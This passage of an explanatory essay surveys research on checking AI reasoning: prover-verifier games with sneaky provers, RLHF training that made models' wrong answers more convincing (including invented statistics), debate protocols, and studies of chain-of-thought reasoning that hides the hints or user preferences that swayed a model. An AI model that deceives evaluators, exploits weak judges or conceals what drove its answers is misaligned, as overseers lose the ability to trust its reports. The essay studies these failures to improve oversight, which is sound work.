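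The wrong solutions in the main test were the provers' ordinary mistakes, not deliberate attempts to fool people. Kirchner and colleagues tested sneaky solutions on people only in an earlier pilot, with ten participants and a one-minute limit. The participants spotted most of the flaws at first but became less accurate in later rounds. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed because participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The figures would understate how much harder the sneaky solutions became to judge if practice helped, and overstate it if people grew tired.

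The pilot gives no reason to think the game makes people harder to fool. The verifier learns from the sneaky prover's tricks in every round, but the people who read the solutions don't. Since both provers are the same model with different instructions, a developer who trains the model to explain clearly in this way also trains it to deceive skillfully.

The rewards also require someone to know the right answers. These are easy to get for school mathematics, but people most need explanations when nobody knows the answer. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained on problems with known answers will also write legible solutions to problems without them. They could not test this because they trained on only one collection of problems.

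Later models show a similar tension between accuracy and legibility. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models increasingly long portions of a strong model's reasoning and recorded how often they could then reach the right answer. Across 12 strong models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped weak models less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th for helpfulness. But a model can do well on both, as Kimi-K2-Thinking came first for helpfulness and third for accuracy.

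In mathematics, weak models also judged reasoning more accurately when it came from the more helpful models. On graduate-level science questions, this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that a weak model can recheck a calculation but can't work out a scientific fact it doesn't know. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility* did not test people. *Variation in Verification* (2025) adds that models have more trouble detecting mistakes made by strong models than by weak ones, so better provers may need better verifiers.

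### One model to solve and another to explain

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem in whatever way worked best, and a second could turn its work into a clear justification. Readers may welcome this, because in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found the raw reasoning of the model DeepSeek R1 harder to interpret, and more tiring, than summaries of it or explanations written afterwards.

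Kim and Lee tried the idea with small models. They trained a solver only to get right answers, then stopped training it and taught a *translator* to rewrite its solutions. A sneaky translator and a verifier played the same game as before. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translator's versions on 56.9%, so the translation lost almost no accuracy.

In their version of the original game, the prover reached only 22.3%. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of splitting the work, because they used different models from Kirchner and colleagues, changed several details of the training and stopped after four rounds. They also acknowledge that their prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may have caused part of the loss. They ran no tests on people, so nobody knows whether the translations are easier for people to check.

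Kim and Lee count a translation as *faithful* if it gives the same final answer as the solver, which it did 99.8% of the time. The translator was also instructed to keep the solver's reasoning, but its reward did not depend on doing so. In one of their examples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator calculated 126 and then gave the answer as 168, leaving out the addition.

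The sneaky translator followed the same two steps and answered 126. A reader can't tell from the working which answer is right, so she has to do the missing addition herself. The shorter translation is easier to read but harder to check, even though it counts as perfectly faithful.

The solver's wrong answers are a further problem, because a faithful translator has to keep them. Kim and Lee acknowledge that in their theoretical game, the faithful translator then has the same goal as the sneaky one, to make a wrong answer convincing. In practice, they penalised convincing versions of wrong answers less than unconvincing ones. The translator made four attempts at each solution, and the reward depended on how each attempt's score for convincingness compared with the average of the four. For a wrong answer, an attempt that scored above average could lose at most about 1.7 points, while one that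 scored below average lost two.

An unfaithful translation does no harm if the reader's check is sound, since a valid argument supports its conclusion whether or not the solver used it. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when it replaced a faulty argument with a valid one in Lean. If the check is not sound, rewriting can remove contradictions and awkward steps that would have helped the reader notice an error. Showing the original next to the translation would let the reader look for them, but would again require reading the part that was hard to follow.

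Changing only the layout of a solution can help people detect its errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to check school mathematics solutions, many with planted mistakes. People detected 73.5% of the errors in ordinary text, 80.6% when they could go through the same solution one step at a time with the important numbers in colour, and 85.6% when the solution was a diagram linking each quantity to the next. They were also slightly faster with the last two layouts.

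A program could check some of the steps as well. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a system that extracts mathematical identities from a model's reasoning and tests them as the model writes. The paper proposes training models to state more claims that can be checked with little compute, but does not try this. Training a translator this way would reward it for keeping the equation 42 + 126 = 168.

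### Rewarding human approval

Many developers have trained models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions become the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to recognise.

In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could also read the story, but they had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues tried two rewards, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general ratings of chatbots.

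In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because they had noticed that people usually wrote two or three simple tests.

Training barely improved the answers, but evaluators accepted them more often. The table gives the share of wrong answers they accepted. The last column gives the highest possible ratio of their acceptance rate for right answers to their acceptance rate for wrong ones, assuming they accepted every right answer.

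| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Highest possible ratio, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4, then 1.5 |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1, then 1.4 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4, then 2.1 |

With the first reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from guessing. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the stories with both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

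Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to spot, for example because they started with one answer and ended with the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Training on approval can therefore remove the kind of contradiction that helped people catch ChatGPT's mistakes in the fact-checking experiment, without improving the answer.

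The programs became harder to read and better at passing the tests people were likely to write. One program written by the trained model passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model gave more right answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

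### A dispute over the evidence

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined the study's code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that much of the effect may come from an unrealistic set-up. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them to 482 before the model saw them during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left too little information to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The model that supplied the reward did not see the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

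The critics repeated the training with the general chatbot ratings. With roughly the original set-up, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. They then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering and gave both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

The critics attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but another of their own runs makes this doubtful. When they kept the newer model and cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the change of model or the added reasoning also made a difference. Their results show that the effect is fragile, but not what causes it. They did not repeat the tests on people or retrain with either of the other two rewards.

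They also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming.

In that version, Wen and colleagues reply that cutting long texts is common outside the richest laboratories, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. Earlier experiments on debate between two models had also used judges who could not read the whole text. Their reply is a fair account of some human supervision, but the paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard practice.

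The dispute doesn't affect the figures for human judgement. The evaluators had the stories, and they accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. It is much less clear how often ordinary RLHF would produce such models. If the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, and the model can't work out which answers are right, it can learn little except how to persuade.

The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides evidence from a separate experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but in a marketplace scenario the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

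## Debates over a text the judge cannot read

A dishonest writer can prepare every word of an explanation before anyone reads it. If the checker can ask questions, the writer also has to prepare for whatever she might ask, which he can't do if she chooses her questions at random.

Suppose that a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. Nothing he writes about the colours would let her check this. But she can put the balls behind her back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, and then show them again and ask him whether she did. If he can tell the balls apart, he will be right every time. If the balls are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right in all of *n* rounds is

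(1/2)^*n*.

This is one in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after 20.

She has then confirmed that there is a difference she can't see, but not that it is a difference in colour, since her friend might be going by a scratch. The test also convinces only her. A film of it would prove little to anyone else, because the two could have agreed on the swaps beforehand.

### What questions add to a certificate

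Computer scientists call an exchange like this an *interactive proof*. A mathematical version concerns two networks of points and lines that may be the same network with different labels. A list that matches up their points is a certificate that they are the same. There is no obvious certificate that they differ, but the checker can secretly choose one network, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which one she started from. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power can always answer correctly, but otherwise the prover can only guess.

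The checker's secret random choices are essential. If the prover could predict her questions, he could write out his answers in advance, and she could confirm nothing beyond NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have certificates. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs, which allow random questions and a tiny chance of error, cover all of PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

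Shamir's method turns the question into algebra, which nobody knows how to do for a question that depends on human judgement. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI look for the mistakes instead. In a *debate*, two models argue for their answers, a human judge picks the winner, and only the winner earns a reward. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can again reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE.

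One of their examples is counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 26. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true numbers are 15 and 10, so if hers add up to 26, at least one is wrong. Say she gives 15 and 11. The other debater, Bob, picks the upper half, and Alice has to divide it the same way. After at most seven divisions, only one number is left, and Alice has to defend a claim such as "99 is prime". The judge only has to do some addition and check one number. For the primes up to a trillion, 40 divisions are enough.

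The judge sees only the part of the argument that the debaters chose to dispute. Similarly, a beginner can judge two expert Go players by letting them finish the game and counting the score. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of places the judge has to look at in the record of a debate need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size.

Real debaters don't play perfectly, and human judges make mistakes. The proposal therefore depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment. In their small test, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Letting two opposing agents choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

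### Stories and quotations

Most early experiments with text used hard questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers who had read a story argued for one of the answers and supported it with up to three quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to search the story. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and quotations, and 71.7% with the story, quotations and arguments.

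The researchers thought that rebuttals might be what was missing, so they added a round of them in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Sixteen of the better judges now had five minutes for each decision and could decline to answer. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and rebuttals. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that debate helped.

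In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the judge see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. For comparison, judges also questioned a single *consultant*, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies.

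Consultants who argued for the wrong answer succeeded 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the consultant to reveal an important piece of evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted. Mistakes in debates happened most often because the honest debater overlooked a good passage or the judge missed a clear argument.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated itself. It was also poor at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one.

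*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports much better debates from AI. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time with only the question and the two possible answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. AI judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time in the same three conditions. People who can read the stories get at least 89% of such questions right, so human judges with a debate did nearly as well without reading them.

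The AI judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is encouraging, given the experiments in which training a single model on human approval made its wrong answers harder to recognise. When there was an opponent, the same pressure to persuade seems to have helped the honest side more.

The quotations probably accounted for much of the judges' accuracy. AI judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations. The judges did better with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, because the arguments gave the dishonest side more opportunity to mislead. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate did not change their accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an AI judge did almost as well when each side argued without seeing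 the other's case.

These debates therefore had little in common with the test of the two balls. Judges seem to have gained mainly because the debaters searched a text that the judges couldn't, and one debater always had a reason to quote what the other left out. This also helps explain the disappointing results of 2022, when judges could already look at the story and the researchers compared arguments and quotations with quotations alone. The later experiments compared debate with much weaker alternatives, either an adviser who lied half the time or no help at all.

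### When nothing is hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions with AI judges, most of them weaker than the debaters. In three sets, the questions were about a text that only the debaters could read. The others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. Debate did better than consultancy on all nine sets. On the three with a hidden text, it also did better than letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge, but giving the judge the text worked better still. On the other six, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

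A consultant who has to lie half the time is also unlike most advisers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer usually has one model to question and no opponent. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested consultants who argued for the answer they would have given anyway. Judges were just as convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right, so their agreement was no evidence that it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing wrong answers but also led them to reject more right ones. On the hidden-text questions, the consultant was right 88% of the time, and judges who mostly went along with it did better overall than judges of debates.

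### Disputed and unfamiliar facts

People had no opinion about the science-fiction stories before they heard the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have opinions. Half of the 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The judges who accepted the consensus and those who were sceptical both improved by about seven percentage points after a debate.

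The consultancy results show that a single adviser can easily mislead a judge. When the consultant was wrong, about half of the judges who had started with the right answer abandoned it. Overall, judges ended up agreeing with 84% of the right consultants and 63% of the wrong ones. The ratio of these rates, 1.3, is the same as in the 2023 experiment in which people read ChatGPT's explanations of its verdicts on factual claims.

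In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and there was no hidden text to quote. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, which makes its improvement weaker evidence that debate helps. The group had about 90 people, and a group that size would reach 57.6% by tossing coins about one time in 11.

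The table compares how often judges chose the right answer. The last column divides this by how often they chose the wrong one. For the two most recent studies, the figures without arguments come from the judges' own answers before the debate.

| Experiment | Without arguments | One adviser | Debate | Ratio in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 73% | – | 72% | 2.5 |
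| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 75% | – | 72% | 3.5 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | – | 74% | 84% | 5.3 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | – | 80% | 78% | 3.5 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 7.3 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 3.2 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% | 60% | 70% | 2.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | 41% | 49% | 58% | 1.4 |

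The ratio is highest where software had confirmed the quotations and lowest where judges had only the debaters' claims to rely on. The experiments differ in many other ways, but Khan and colleagues had warned that this might happen. Without verified evidence, a debater can invent a story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge cannot check it. Mock jurors had a similar problem with opposing expert witnesses.

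Combining several judges' answers helped in the 2026 experiment. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges talk to each other brought no further improvement, though it had helped with the riddle about Paul and Linda.

AI judges gave mixed results. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These results matter because training can involve millions of debates, too many for people to judge, so developers would use AI judges for most of them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that adding a critic to training with an AI judge made a model less likely to earn rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes. But Carro and colleagues also describe a study in which debaters trained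 on mathematics learned to exploit a weaker AI judge, even as accuracy rose.

### A mistake that nobody can find

Bob could refute Alice's count of the primes because he knew which half was wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a harder case, the *obfuscated argument*. A dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion in many plausible steps, and neither the judge nor the honest debater can tell which step is wrong.

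For example, imagine a debate in 1880 about whether 2^67 − 1 is prime. Lucas's test had shown that it was not, but nobody knew its factors. Alice says it is prime. If she were wrong, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, which is about 12 billion. She divides that range into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor.

Nine of these claims are true. Bob knows that one is false, but he can only guess which. If he guesses wrong, he attacks a true claim and loses. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones. He would have to guess right about ten times in a row to reach the factor, a chance of about one in ten billion. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't give it away under questioning. A modern computer would find it quickly, but the same method works with the much larger numbers used in encryption.

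The judge can't side with Bob just for insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say this about any sound argument. In this case he could try to take the judge through Lucas's test instead, but an honest debater won't always have a second argument that the judge can follow. Another remedy is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person can check, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version may be far too long even for an AI to produce.

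### Betting on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true, alone and in combination with the others.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
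4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach one that the judge can check directly.

Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses points if she is wrong.

In the debate about 2^67 − 1, Bob can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, but that exactly one of the ten does contain one. He is therefore still certain that Alice's conclusion is false. Suppose she picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. If the judge could then look up the truth, she would gain 0.1 points nine times in ten and lose 0.9 points the other time, for an average of

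0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She would also average zero by saying that 90% is too high. To gain anything, she would have to know more than Bob about where the factor is, but her trick works only if neither of them knows.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can always find probabilities that leave a dishonest Alice almost nothing to gain. He needs more computing power than she does, but not much more if she can make only a few smaller claims at a time. Their upper limit on the computation he needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

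An honest Alice also has to be able to beat a dishonest Bob. Suppose her argument has ten steps, all true and all necessary. Bob again gives each step a 90% chance and says that exactly one of them is false. He has rejected a true conclusion, although he is off by only 0.1 on each step. The rules compensate by raising the stakes each time the debaters move to a smaller claim, so Alice can expose small errors and win back more than she has lost.

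How much the stakes have to rise depends on the argument's *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if a chance of at most ε of being wrong about each step leads to a chance of at most ρε of being wrong about the conclusion. When ten steps are all necessary, ρ is 10, so 10% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Suppose instead the conclusion is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. Then 10% doubt about each study creates at most 40% doubt about the conclusion. To reject it outright, Bob would have to be off by at least 25% on some of the studies, so Alice has a larger error to expose.

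The method needs the honest prover to have a stable argument whose smaller claims she can all answer correctly. She can then expect a score of at least

1/ρ^(*d* + 1),

where *d* is the number of levels of smaller claims. With five levels, this is about one in 4,000 if ρ is 4 and one in a million if ρ is 10. Bob's probabilities have to be accurate enough to keep a dishonest Alice's score well below this, so the guarantee soon becomes expensive as arguments get deeper or less stable.

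Stability was hard to define. An earlier version of the paper defined it in a way that led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the error.

If the only arguments for a true conclusion are unstable, Bob can defeat them and the judge will reject the conclusion. The protocol gives up completeness to keep its soundness, which means it rejects some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones. This matters little in mathematics, because even when a proof needs every one of its steps, a program such as Lean can check them all. It matters more when an engineer argues that a reactor is safe because 40 separate parts will all work, since no program can check that argument and a small doubt about each part is enough to defeat it.

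## Written reasoning that does not show how a model reached its answer

Someone asks a language model whether 1,003 is prime. The model answers no, because 17 × 59 = 1,003. It may have searched for the factors, remembered them from its training or copied them from an answer key in the prompt. A reader can confirm the answer by doing the multiplication, without knowing how the model found the factors.

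Suppose a homeowner asks an AI assistant whether to repair her roof or replace it. The assistant recommends a new roof and gives four reasons, such as the roof's age and the cost of past leaks. She can confirm that all four are true, but not that they outweigh the price or that the assistant hasn't left out better reasons for a repair. She has to trust that it weighed both sides. It could have given the same four reasons if it had recommended a new roof only because it had read in her emails that she wanted one.

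Suppose that honest weighing leads the assistant to recommend a new roof 80% of the time when replacement is the better choice and 30% of the time when repair is. The ratio between these rates is about 2.7, so the recommendation is worth something. An assistant that always followed her wishes would recommend a new roof in both cases, a ratio of 1. If it follows her wishes half the time and weighs the reasons the other half, the ratio is

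(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 1.4.

A language model's *chain of thought* is the step-by-step text it writes before or with its answer. *Faithfulness* is how closely this stated reasoning matches what produced the answer. (Kim and Lee used "faithful" differently, for a rewritten solution that kept the original's final answer.) Faithfulness matters to anyone who takes some of the reasoning on trust, but someone who checks every step can ignore it.

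### Planting a hint

Researchers can't easily see inside a model what produced an answer, so they plant a cause of their own and look for it in the text. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the following procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
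3. If the model switches to the hinted option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Among these cases, count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The six kinds of hint came from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), which had tested models in a similar way. Young reports that in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of honesty.

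Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions and found higher rates of acknowledgment. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it had influenced them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier one, perhaps partly because Young worded the hints more explicitly.

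The result also depends heavily on who judges the text. Young repeated the count with a search for telltale phrases, followed by a vote among three other models when the search found nothing:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
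| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search counted any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on it. If a model notes the professor's opinion and then argues for the same option on other grounds, the phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 may not. Even by the stricter count, only about one in ten of the 29,880 runs with these hints ended in an unacknowledged switch to the hinted wrong answer. But a user may not see the acknowledgement. Young's keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning, compared with 28.6% of the answers written for the user.

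Anthropic reported that the test no longer worked on some newer Claude models because they used such hints much less, and in some settings hardly at all. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that all thirty still followed some wrong hints. The newest GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed them most, and they rarely mentioned doing so. However, OpenAI lets outsiders see only a summary of its models' reasoning, so the full text may have mentioned more hints.

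Redwood also found that judges disagree about single cases. One question concerned an 87-year-old woman who refused insulin, understanding that she would die without it. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning first favoured respecting her refusal, but its final answer was to ask a court for a guardian, which planted grading code had marked as correct. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the reasoning depended on the code, and Claude 3 Opus judged that it didn't. A reader who hadn't seen the code could still have noticed that the argument pointed to a different answer from the one the model gave.

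All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a right one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points when Redwood left out questions that the models sometimes solved without help. This pattern is better than the reverse for someone deciding whether to accept an answer, since an unacknowledged hint that is right doesn't lead her to accept a wrong answer. But it may lead her to accept one later, because she will overestimate the model and trust it on questions where it has no hint.

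Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the homeowner's in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open models for advice on matters of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included hints about the user's leanings. When the advice matched the user's side, they checked whether the chain of thought included an explicit decision to tailor the advice to the user.

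All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when they had a summary of it. They also stated it less often when the material came from a software tool than when it was in the user's message. The second gap ranged from eight percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. An assistant that searches someone's email works under both of the worse conditions, since it reads raw emails and gets them through a tool.

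Some of these matches may be coincidences. Each question had two sides, and the answers followed the user's side only 43% to 58% of the time, about what one would expect if the model ignored the user's side. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### When the task is too hard to do without writing

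If the stated reasoning doesn't mention a hint, that doesn't prove the reasoning is false. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) make this objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* and recommend other tests as well, such as corrupting the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that a hint can make an answer more likely without appearing in the written reasoning.

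For example, suppose that an argument for option C depends on three judgement calls, and that a hint raises the chance of each favouring C from 50% to 80%. The chance that all three favour C rises from about 13% to 51%. The text may accurately record the three judgements that led to the answer and omit only the hint's influence on them. A reader who can't assess those judgements herself has to take them on trust, so an accurate record of them gives her little assurance.

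The evaluation organisation METR offers a stronger defence of written reasoning in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint in the text. But if the model needs to write to work something out, the important steps should appear.

METR tested this with mathematics problems that the models had failed to solve in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses very unlikely. Each problem came with a clue, and some of the 131 clues took work to decipher. One clue is an email with a brainteaser about a piece of pasta that is eight inches long after a donkey has eaten three inches, followed by a reply mentioning that the target answer is four more than the original length. The model has to calculate 8 + 3 + 4 = 15.

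METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models could not have used the clue without writing out their reasoning. In only three did a model plausibly neither show the main steps of its reasoning nor mention the clue. This standard is looser than the earlier one. In METR's invented example, a model that says it saw the numbers in a dream but shows the whole calculation would pass. When METR required the models to mention the clue, they often failed, even with difficult clues. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have led them to write more about the clues.

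The looser standard is still useful to someone checking an answer. A reader who finds a sum about pasta in the solution to a geometry problem can see that the sum doesn't solve the problem, whatever source the solution gives for it. Given only the question and the written work, OpenAI's o3 correctly flagged 99.3% of the solutions that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

This helps the homeowner less, because a model can pick a side and list four reasons for it without much intermediate work. A faithful chain of thought can also be wrong, since a model can write down exactly how it reached its answer and still have made a mistake on the way.

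### Right answers with false steps

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade proofs by 11 models for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model earned 12.6 of the 42 points, and most earned fewer than about two. The models still nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. Their most common fault was bad logic, and o3-mini often called an essential step "trivial" and skipped it.

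These scores are long out of date. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.4 at 95.24% on the 2026 olympiad. But the earlier models had already done well in contests that score only a final number, so their correct final answers had hidden weak arguments. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy with and without checking the proof, on problems that have a final answer. When the proof also had to be valid, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

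A model can also reason correctly and then give a wrong final answer. In the olympiad study, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number solved one of the problems, but gave only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer.

A right answer can follow a false step because the mistake makes no difference, because two mistakes cancel out, or because the model corrects the mistake without writing the correction down. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) explains that in the last case, someone who followed the written steps would not reach the model's answer. If a solution states that 7 × 8 = 54 but then uses 56, the text can't be a complete record of the calculation. The 54 may be only a slip, or the model may have produced the answer from memory and written the steps to fit.

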